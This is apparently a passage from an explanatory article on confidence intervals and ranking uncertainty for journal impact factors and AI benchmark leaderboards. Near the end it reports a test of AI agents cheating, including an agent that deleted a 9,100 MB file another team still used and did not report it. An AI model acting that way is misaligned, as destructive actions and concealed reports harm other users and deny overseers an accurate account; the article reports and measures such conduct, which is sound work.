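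Its page has a more serious warning for anyone comparing decimals, which is that developers have not always used the same number of problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch calculates that leaving out 16 problems could change a score by up to 3.2 points in an extreme case, though it expects the real effect to be far smaller. It has also estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed, or 25 to 50 problems, while the first and second models in Vals AI's table are three problems apart.

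### What leaderboards print in late 2026

Some of the best-known AI leaderboards now give more information about uncertainty than Journal Citation Reports ever has. Others still print only a score and a rank, without an interval.

Arena, formerly LMArena, has visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores on a scale similar to Elo and prints them as whole numbers with a margin of error. In its text table from late 2026, two Google models were first and second with 1550 ± 13 and 1547 ± 7, followed by a Meta model with 1533 ± 8. The leader had a wider margin than the runner-up because it had 3,309 votes, against 15,792.

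In January 2026 Arena changed how it handles ties. It now gives every model its own rank and a "rank spread", the range of positions that the models' confidence intervals allow. The spread was 1–3 for both Google models and 1–7 for the Meta model. It can be much wider further down the leaderboard. The model in 24th place scored 1499 ± 13 and could have been anywhere from 9th to 48th.

The individual ranks still look more exact than they are. Seven models in the same table scored 1484 but were ranked 39 to 45, presumably by decimals that Arena doesn't print. Garfield used extra digits to avoid ties. Arena's rank column also avoids them, but the column to its right shows that the order is uncertain.

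Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, handles ties differently on its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. It ranks each model by counting the models that are significantly better and adding one. A model counts as significantly better if the bottom of its 95% confidence interval is above the top of the other model's interval. Models with the same count share a rank even if their scores differ.

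Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a table for the questions without images, shows the results. The top three models scored 18.57 ± 1.57, 13.97 ± 1.40 and 11.1 ± 1.26, and none of those intervals overlapped. Seven models then shared fourth place, with scores from 8.61 down to 6.58. The lower end of the highest model's interval was 7.48 and the upper end of the lowest model's was 7.58, so the two just overlapped. Rounding to one decimal, as Clarivate does, would have spread the same seven models over five positions.

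The next model, with 5.53 ± 0.92, was eighth rather than eleventh because only seven models were significantly better than it. The intervals of the three lowest-scoring models tied for fourth overlapped with its own. Scale's ties therefore depend on how uncertain the scores are, unlike Clarivate's. Printing two decimals does no harm here, since the margin printed beside the score is more than 1.00 for most of the models near the top.

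Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified is closer to the old impact factor. It has columns for cost, text processed and time per problem, but none for an interval. Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 second with 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.20%. Equal scores get different ranks, so four entries with 76.40%, or 382 problems each, were ranked 37th to 40th. Vals AI stopped adding new models to this table in September 2026 because the scores had come too close to the maximum.

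| List | Basis of each score | Digits | Interval | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarivate, Journal Citation Reports | The journal's papers from two years | One decimal | No | Equal printed values share a rank |
| Arena, text | Votes, often thousands per model | Whole numbers | Yes | Every model has its own rank, with a range beside it |
| Scale AI, Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions, fewer in the text-only version | Two decimals in the 2025 text-only table | Yes, 95% | Models with the same number of significantly better rivals share a rank |
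| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems | Two decimals | No | Equal scores get different ranks |

A leaderboard's plus-or-minus margin may not be a confidence interval in the usual sense, even if the leaderboard calls it one. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a university leaderboard for a smaller version of the same benchmark, uses the term for the range between a system's lowest and highest runs. One entry has a score of 61.00% plus or minus 7 points, based on two runs, so the runs must have scored 54% and 68%. If two runs are independent, the chance that the system's median score lies between them is only about 50%, compared with the usual 95%. The range also leaves out any uncertainty from the choice of problems, because both runs used the same ones. If both runs had the same score, the margin would be zero, however few problems the benchmark had.

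## Calculating an interval for a score and for a difference

### The standard error of an impact factor

Clarivate could print a margin beside every impact factor. The standard error of an average requires only a standard deviation and a number of papers, and Clarivate knows how many citations each paper has. Stern (2013), in *Uncertainty Measures for Economics Journal Impact Factors*, did the calculation for all 230 economics journals that had a five-year impact factor in the 2011 edition of Journal Citation Reports. (The five-year version averages over papers from the previous five years instead of two.)

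The method starts with the number of citations each of a journal's papers received in the year in question. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (König, Stern and Tol, 2022) restates the method, in which the standard error is the standard deviation of those counts divided by the square root of the number of papers. Suppose a journal has 500 papers, an impact factor of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 10 citations. Its standard error is 10/√500, or about 0.45, and its 95% confidence interval is 5.0 ± 0.9. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 papers with replacement from the journal's own list and recalculates the average, gives practically the same standard error.

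The standard deviation is large because papers in the same journal differ so much in citations. König and his co-authors analyzed citation counts for 88,928 articles in 319 economics journals and found that the journal explained only 16% of the variation, while the rest was between articles in the same journal.

Stern's blog post about his 2013 paper adds that journals with few articles or very skewed citations had the widest intervals. A journal of experimental economics, for example, ranked 23rd partly because one article had far more citations than any other. Without that article, its impact factor would still have been a respectable 1.8.

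When citations are extremely skewed, the formula can give an interval that includes impossible values. In Antonoyiannakis's 2017 data, *Acta Crystallographica A* had 114 papers with an average of 7.62 citations, and one of those papers had 637. That paper alone raises the standard deviation to at least 59 and the standard error to at least 5.6. The 95% interval then runs from about −3.3 to 18.5, although a citation average can't be negative. The bootstrap avoids negative values, but about 37% of its random samples would miss the top paper, and the average in those samples would be only about 2.

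### The Poisson shortcut

Someone without the citation counts for individual papers can't use Stern's method. Several researchers have therefore tried to calculate an interval from just the impact factor and the number of papers, using the Poisson distribution. This distribution describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate, such as calls to a switchboard. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, equals its mean. If citations behaved like this, a journal with $N$ papers and an impact factor of $f$ would have

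$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

For the journal with 500 papers and an impact factor of 5.0, this gives √(5/500), or 0.10. The citation counts themselves gave 0.45.

Nieuwenhuysen and Rousseau (1988) used a formula of this kind to calculate 99% intervals for the *American Journal of Cardiology*, and got 5.35 to 5.78 for 1983 and 3.97 to 4.28 for 1984. They noted that the formula ignored random variation in the number of papers published.

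A 2007 study in *BMC Medical Research Methodology* calculated Bayesian intervals for journals in research and experimental medicine. A Bayesian analysis starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them with the data. The resulting range, called a credible interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions are right. The study let the underlying citation rate differ between journals but not between papers in the same journal. Its author acknowledged that allowing for differences between papers would have widened the intervals, but it would have required data on 19,393 articles.

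Bornmann (2017), in *Confidence intervals for Journal Impact Factors*, proposed using the numbers of papers and citations to calculate intervals and judge whether two impact factors differed significantly. Stern (2017), in *Comment on Bornmann (2017)*, replied that the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, was not an appropriate simplification. Of the 229 economics journals in his data with an impact factor above zero, only four had a variance as small as their mean. For the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the citation counts gave a standard error of 0.57 and the Poisson formula gave 0.2, so the Poisson interval would have been about a third of the proper width.

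The shortcut fails because papers in the same journal differ in quality, topic and age, and so have different expected numbers of citations. The variance of the counts is then the average of those expected numbers plus their variance, and the Poisson formula leaves out the second part. Suppose half of the 500 papers have an expected count of 1 and the other half 9. The average is still 5, but the variance is 5 + 16 = 21. The standard error is √(21/500), or 0.20, twice the Poisson figure. Real citations are often far more uneven. In the 2017 data for all journals together, the variance was about 23 times the mean.

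Stern downloaded his data and did the main calculations in one day, and he thought Clarivate could very easily publish standard errors. Journal Citation Reports now includes citation distributions, so its subscribers need the shortcut much less.

### The margin on a benchmark score

For a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, the corresponding shortcut works. Miller gives the formula for a share $p$ of right answers to $n$ items:

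$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

These are the results for a score of 80%:

| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | ±14.3 | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.8 | ±1.6 | 78.4% to 81.6% |

A reader can calculate all of this from the printed score and the number of items, because together they determine how many answers were right and wrong. An impact factor of 5.0 from 500 papers doesn't determine the standard error, which would be zero if every paper had five citations and 5.0 if one paper had all 2,500.

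Leaving out the interval is therefore a less serious fault on a leaderboard than in Journal Citation Reports, if the leaderboard states the number of items. Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified has no margins, but a reader can calculate that Claude Opus 5's 97.00% on 500 problems has a margin of about 1.5 points.

The formula applies only to marks of 0 and 1. If graders give partial credit, the true standard error is usually smaller. Miller points out that the report on the Llama 3 models used the formula even for tests with fractional marks, which tends to make the intervals too wide. $n$ must be the number of different items, not the total number of answers from repeated runs.

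### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The usual interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), so it needs enough items to be accurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested it on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

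With 100 items, the usual 95% interval missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Intervals for smaller benchmarks were less reliable, and bootstrap intervals also missed too often.

The 7.5% miss rate is an average over models of every ability, and the formula does much worse near the ends of the scale. If a model gets every answer right, $1-p$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling 50 right answers can only produce right answers. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will get all 50 items right about 36% of the time, and the interval will miss the true accuracy each time, so the usual "95%" interval can contain it at most 64% of the time.

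Scores near 100% are now common. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them (98%). The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from 94.1% to 101.9%, which includes impossible scores above 100%.

Bowyer and his co-authors recommend either the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, or a simple Bayesian one. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true accuracy $\theta$, calculates the standard error that a model with that accuracy would have, and keeps $\theta$ if the observed score $p$ is close enough:

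$$|p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Take a true accuracy of 90%. Its standard error on 50 items is 4.2 points, so a score of 98% is 1.9 standard errors away and 90% stays in the interval. At 89% the distance is just over two standard errors, so 89% is out. Solving for the two limits gives

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

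where $z$ is 1.96. For 49 out of 50 the interval is 89.5% to 99.6%. It extends much further below the score than above it, as it should when there is almost no room above. The Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, is almost the same at 89.6% to 99.5%.

| Right answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
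| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 400 of 500 | 76.5% to 83.5% | 76.3% to 83.3% |

By 500 items, the choice of method hardly matters at a score of 80%. Bowyer and his co-authors agree that the usual formula works with thousands of items, and they deliberately give no exact number at which it becomes safe. But the better methods take almost no computation and do no worse on large benchmarks, so there is little reason to keep the usual formula for single scores.

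None of these intervals allows for marking mistakes. Chandra and his team at first thought Astra had got several more physics problems wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions.

### Items that come in groups

Wilson's formula, like the usual one, assumes that the items are independent, but in many benchmarks they come in groups, or clusters. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and one error in interpreting the passage may make most of a model's answers wrong. An evaluator therefore learns less from these questions than from a dozen that are each about a different passage.

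Miller measured how clustering affected the standard errors of Anthropic's models' scores on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the clusters raised it to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems each translated into ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

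His method requires the result for every item. For each pair of items in the same cluster, it multiplies the two results' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the calculation. If a model tends to get whole clusters right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

A simpler formula from survey statistics shows how much clusters of equal size matter:

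$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If $\rho$ is 0, the clusters make no difference. If it is 1, every item in a cluster has the same result, so the cluster provides only as much information as one item.

This formula suits the humanoid robot test in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Language models control a simulated robot in ten household and industrial tasks. After five practice episodes on a task, each model gets ten scored episodes in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes.

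If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the 95% interval about 51% to 71%. But a model that can do a task will probably succeed at it in most rooms. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1.92. The standard error rises to 9.4 points and the interval widens to about 43% to 79%, as if there had been only 27 independent episodes. A correlation of 0.1 would give a standard error of 6.7 points, and 0.5 would give 11.4. The larger standard errors apply if the ten tasks stand in for other tasks a robot might do, but not if the only question is how the model does on these ten.

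Real correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the details in templates. Qiu had a small language model answer the problems and compared ways of choosing 100 of them. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between selections when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The usual interval was about as wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the model's score on the full set fell from 99% to 51%.

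For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation was only 0.034. A small correlation can still matter when clusters are large. If each repository had about 42 problems, the formula would raise the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 to 2.8 points. The formula is approximate. For the GSM-Symbolic selections, it predicted that the variation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but Qiu measured a factor of 3.5, partly because his 100 separate templates made up a large share of all those available.

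The correlation is hard to estimate from a benchmark with only a few clusters. One common method is a bootstrap that draws whole clusters instead of single items. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the right value 85% of the time. When Qiu took 40 SWE-bench problems from a single repository, the intervals never contained the right value, because data from one repository cannot show how repositories differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other questions, or from earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widening the usual interval to match. For the robot test, that would mean using results from other models or other tasks.

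Citation counts can be clustered too. A review article may cite ten papers from the same journal, which adds one citation to each paper's count. Stern calculates the standard error as if papers were independent, so it may be somewhat too small for journals where this happens often.

### Two models on the same items

Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know whether one model is better than another. If the two models answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

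$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76%, each on 100 items. Their standard errors are 4.0 and 4.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 4 ± 11.5 points.

On most leaderboards, though, the models answer the same items. If a set of questions happens to be hard, both scores fall and the difference between them may hardly change. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each item. The 100 results might look like this:

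| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 70 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 14 |

On 84 of the items the models have the same result, and the difference is zero. Only the other 16 can separate them. If $b$ is the number of items that only A gets right and $c$ is the number that only B gets right, then

$$\text{standard error of the difference} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

which here is √(16 − 0.16)/100, or 4.0 points. The interval for A's lead narrows to 4 ± 7.8 points. It still includes zero, so the test doesn't show that A is better. But if the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, a 4-point lead would become significant with about 380 items in a paired comparison, against about 820 in an unpaired one. Miller calls this a "free" reduction, because it requires no new questions or answers. The saving depends on the models finding the same items hard.

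Readers can't calculate the standard error of the difference between two models from a leaderboard that prints only totals. If two models score 80% and 76% on 100 questions, they may disagree on as few as four questions or as many as 44, so the standard error could be anywhere from 2.0 to 6.6 points. Published averages are similarly not enough to calculate an interval for an impact factor. Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

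Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as Scale's ranking does, is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for their difference. In Scale's text-only table for Humanity's Last Exam, the highest and lowest of the seven models tied for fourth place scored 8.61 ± 1.13 and 6.58 ± 1.00. These intervals overlap, but the difference is 2.03 points with a margin of 1.51, even without pairing, so it would have been significant in a direct comparison of the two models.

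When models disagree on only a few items, counting is more reliable than the formula. If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. Sixteen tosses split 10–6 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, so A's lead could easily be luck.

In the physics test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems to Astra's 49. Chandra and colleagues report that Astra solved every problem that any other model solved, so the two models differed on three problems, all in Astra's favour. If each of those results were a coin toss, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. On one of the three, Opus repeatedly hit its limit on output length and gave no valid answer. It solved that problem in the version of the test without web access, where both models scored 46.

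The coin-toss argument also gives a rule that readers can apply without the results for individual items. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time. If each model had one run with answers marked right or wrong, a lead of five items or fewer can therefore never be significant at the usual 5% level, however many items the benchmark has. Whether a larger lead is significant depends on how often the models disagree. The smallest lead that could be significant, six items, equals 20 points on a 30-question exam and 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. In Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 was three problems ahead of second place and four ahead of third, so neither lead is convincing.

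Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired interval also fell well short of 95% coverage on small benchmarks. They recommend a Bayesian version that accounts for the correlation between the models. A version that ignores the pairing is easier to program and still reasonable, but its intervals can be wider than necessary.

No two journals publish the same papers, so a paired comparison is impossible and the difference between their impact factors always has the larger, unpaired standard error. For two journals with 500 papers each and a standard deviation of 10 citations per paper, that standard error is 0.63, so their impact factors would have to differ by more than 1.2 to be significantly different. The Poisson shortcut would put the threshold at only about 0.3 for impact factors near 5. Clarivate ranks one journal above another for a difference of 0.1.

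## What the interval is a statement about

Clarivate counts the citations to every article and review that a journal published in two years, rather than to a sample of them, so some researchers would say that an impact factor needs no confidence interval. *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis* (Williams and Bornmann, 2015) illustrates this objection with an election, in which opinion polls have a margin of error but nobody needs to estimate who won once officials have counted the votes.

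Williams and Bornmann reject the objection. They and their opponents write mostly about universities and individual researchers, but the arguments apply equally to journals, and also to AI benchmarks, where a model usually answers every item.

### The case against imagined populations

Schneider (2011) argues in *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* that most such intervals have no clear meaning. He was responding to Opthof and Leydesdorff, who had calculated standard errors for the citation scores of researchers at a medical centre in Amsterdam. One researcher, with 65 publications from 1997 to 2006, scored 0.91 ± 0.11, where the world average is 1. Opthof and Leydesdorff concluded that this score did not differ significantly from the average.

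Schneider asked what the 65 publications were a sample of. They were probably all of the researcher's publications in the database. In that case, 0.91 is simply their average, and the only remaining question is whether it is far enough below 1 to matter.

The interval could describe all the publications that the same career might have produced if it were replayed. Statisticians call an imagined larger group like this a super-population. Schneider objects that nobody can replay a career or describe the process that selected the one that happened. He also finds the idea circular, because people define the super-population as whatever population the data would be a random sample of. He accepts imaginary populations when a well-understood random process generates the data, as in radioactive decay, but he doubts that social processes such as citation work like that.

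He doesn't claim that a complete count is free of errors. Databases miss some citations and attach others to the wrong paper, which is why Vanclay found 143 citations to *Forestry* when the official impact factor used 127. A confidence interval doesn't cover such mistakes, because a bootstrap that resamples a journal's papers a thousand times reuses the same faulty counts each time.

Schneider also complains that people mistake statistical significance for importance. His example is a 1983 comparison of two journals' impact factors. The test statistic was 1.98, just above the 1.96 threshold for significance. He calculated that the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions.

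### Two replies

Williams and Bornmann first reply that today's complete data are a sample once future cases are included. They quote the statisticians Deming and Stephan, who wrote in 1941 that a census used for prediction is only a sample. People use impact factors for prediction too. An author who picks a journal in 2026 for its 2025 impact factor hopes that the journal's next papers will be cited as often as those from 2023 and 2024. But the next papers aren't a random draw from the same pool, since editors leave and topics go out of fashion. An interval calculated from the old papers therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty in the prediction.

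Their other reply, which they find more persuasive, is that luck affects citations, so the counts would change if the citation process could be repeated. A record of 100 coin tosses is complete, but another 100 tosses would probably give a different number of heads. Similarly, a paper might have appeared in an issue that more people read, or someone might have casually mentioned it to a researcher who then cited it.

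They add that significance tests are common in class-action employment cases, even when the employer's records cover every employee. If women earn less than men at a company, the court wants to know whether a fair system of setting wages could have produced the gap by chance.

### What to hold fixed

Ludo Waltman, who co-wrote the Leiden Manifesto's call for error bars, later became sceptical of confidence intervals for citation data. In *Conceptual difficulties in the use of statistical inference in citation analysis*, Waltman (2016) agrees that luck plays a part in citations, but argues that "repeating the citation process" has no definite meaning until someone decides what can change. A paper might get different referees, appear in another journal or even be about another topic. A whole research community might lose interest in the subject. The amount of randomness depends on which changes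 are allowed, a choice Waltman considers subjective.

He distinguishes three levels of randomness:

- Citations to a paper: the papers stay the same, but researchers overlook some relevant work and choose somewhat arbitrarily among the rest.
- Papers by a researcher or institution: some papers turn out better than others, and the mix could have been different.
- Researchers in an institution: some are more talented than others, and the institution could have employed different people.

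Waltman thinks that Williams and Bornmann mix up the first two levels. Their examples are about luck in how often a given paper is cited, but their calculations treat all of an institution's papers as having the same expected impact, so differences in quality between papers also count as chance. He places Stern's standard errors for journals at the level of papers too.

The choice of level can change an interval considerably. In the earlier example, a journal has 500 papers, half with an expected count of 1 citation and half with 9. If the papers stay fixed, the interval reflects only luck in the citations, and the impact factor is 5.0 ± 0.2. If the journal could have published other papers of the same general kind, the interval also reflects the differences between papers and widens to 5.0 ± 0.4.

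The Poisson shortcut gives the narrower interval. That interval is correct for luck in the citations to a fixed set of papers, provided that citations arrive independently, which they may not, since early citations can attract later ones. It is too narrow for comparing the kinds of papers that two journals tend to publish, which is what Stern's method is for. For a real journal, nobody can directly separate luck from differences between papers, because each paper has only one citation history.

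Waltman advises describing the data and avoiding statistical inference. If people want some indication of uncertainty, he suggests stability intervals, which the Leiden Ranking of universities uses. These come from bootstrapping an institution's publications.

A stability interval is calculated in the same way as a bootstrap confidence interval, but it describes only how much the average depends on particular papers. *Acta Crystallographica A* would have a very wide one because of its single highly cited paper. That is useful to know even if the journal's 114 papers are not a sample from a larger population. But anyone who uses stability intervals to decide whether one journal generally publishes more-cited papers than another is again drawing a conclusion about a larger population.

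### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the election argument also applies to a model that has answered all 500 problems in a benchmark depends on which of two quantities an evaluator wants to know (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Their NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), defines benchmark accuracy as a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its expected score on all items similar to them.

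A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so even benchmark accuracy has some uncertainty, unlike an election result. Citations to a fixed set of papers similarly depend partly on luck. Generalized accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, because the benchmark could have contained other questions, much as a journal could have published other papers.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. A model always solves 70 of them, never solves 10 and has an even chance on the other 20. Its expected score is 80%. If $p_i$ is its chance of solving item $i$ and $p$ is the average of those chances, the variance of a single mark splits into two parts:

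$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - p)^2$$

The left side is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The first part on the right comes from inconsistent answers. Only the 20 uncertain items contribute to it, with 0.25 each, so it is 0.05. The second part comes from differences between items and is 0.11.

The simple standard error uses the whole 0.16. This is right for generalized accuracy, where both parts matter, but too large for benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed and only the 0.05 matters. Running the model ten times and averaging divides the 0.05 by ten and leaves the 0.11 as it was. These are the 95% margins:

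| Target | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±4.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±7.8 points | ±6.6 points |

Adding runs would shrink the margin for benchmark accuracy towards zero, but the margin for generalized accuracy would never fall below 6.5 points unless the benchmark got more items. An evaluator with only one run can calculate the 0.16 but can't tell how much of it comes from inconsistency.

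Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST, the simple intervals on GPQA-Diamond were much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. They were valid for generalized accuracy, but intervals based on repeated runs were narrower.

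The narrowest valid intervals came from a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes the difficulties follow a bell curve. Its intervals are narrower because it makes more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

The balance between inconsistency on each question and differences between questions varies from test to test. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On Formal Fallacies, where they judged whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores differed less between questions. Repeated runs would therefore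 help more in estimating generalized accuracy on Formal Fallacies, and additional questions would help more on Penguins in a Table.

NIST also found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The earlier paired comparison shows how this can happen. Out of 100 items, model A solved 10 that B failed, and B solved 6 that A failed. If both models give the same answers every time, A's benchmark accuracy is 4 points higher, with no uncertainty. But those 16 items are a small sample of the questions on which the two models might disagree, so A's lead in generalized accuracy is 4 ± 7.8 points, and B might be better on another benchmark like this one.

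Benchmark accuracy is enough for someone who wants to know which model did best on the 2026 AIME. But most people who consult a leaderboard want to use a model for tasks other than the test questions, so they need generalized accuracy.

### Answers, prompts and subjects

"Questions like these" can mean more questions on the same subjects or questions on new subjects, and the uncertainty may be very different. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared several such choices using one set of results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Fifteen models had answered each question with 100 differently worded prompts. Neuhof and Benjamini randomly chose 100 questions per subject, which gave them 570,000 answers from each model (57 subjects × 100 questions × 100 prompts).

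Neuhof and Benjamini first treated every answer as a separate unit. All 15 models were then clearly distinguishable, and each had only one possible rank. With so many units, the standard error of a score can't be more than 0.5/√570,000, or 0.07 points. But the 100 answers to the same question are far from independent, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this result applies only to the questions and prompts they used.

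Next they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, with one average score per subject. The models' possible ranks now overlapped. For example, any of three models could have been fourth.

The average lead of one model over another is the same in both analyses, but its standard error differs. Suppose a model leads by 1 point overall, and its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points. With the 57 subjects as units, the standard error is 5/√57, or 0.66 points, so the lead is 1 ± 1.3 points and could be due to the choice of subjects. With answers as units, the margin would be less than 0.3 points.

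A third analysis used the 100 prompts as units, and the ranks were about as clear as when every answer counted separately. A random selection of 57 prompts gave consistent results, so this wasn't just because there were more prompts than subjects. The comparison between models depended much more on the subject than on how the prompt was worded. Adding more prompts would therefore do little to show how the models would rank on new subjects.

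In virology, almost all of the models were statistically equivalent, while in clinical knowledge they formed several distinct groups. Neuhof and Benjamini classified 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could be placed in the top three.

They also repeated the analysis, this time requiring one model to lead another by more than 2 points. Ranks then overlapped even when each answer was treated as a separate unit. Some of the clear differences in the first analysis were therefore too small to matter much in practice, which was Schneider's complaint about the two journals.

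### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

The same question arises with the cheating rates that Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the tracker shows it to one decimal place. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

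These are some of the rates, including three reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows how many scenarios would produce each average if a model cheated every time in those scenarios and never in the others.

| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
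| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal writes "scenarios", but 0.8% of the 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With only one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and the rates would move in steps of 0.8 percentage points. This fits Astra's 0.8% but not Sol's 1.1%, so at least some scenarios probably had several variants.

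More runs would make the decimal more accurate for these 25 scenarios, but they wouldn't add new scenarios. If Gemini 4 Neon always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23, every repetition of the test would give exactly 8.0%. But if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations in which an agent might cheat, the Wilson interval for 2 out of 25 is 2.2% to 25.0%.

If Neon instead cheats 8% of the time in every scenario, the choice of scenarios hardly matters and additional runs would be very useful. Both cases give the same average, so readers need the results for each scenario to tell which is closer to the truth. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments. If a model behaves similarly throughout an environment, there are effectively fewer than 25 independent scenarios.

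The largest differences don't depend on any of this. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is 54.8 points higher than Neon's, and the margin on that difference would be about 25 points even if the results were as uneven across scenarios as the two averages allow. The 3.3-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra is much less certain, because it could come from a single scenario in which Fable cheats most of the time and Astra doesn't.

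### Nobody drew the items at random

An interval for generalized accuracy treats the items as a random sample, but benchmark makers rarely choose them that way. Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 code repositories, which were not randomly sampled from all software.

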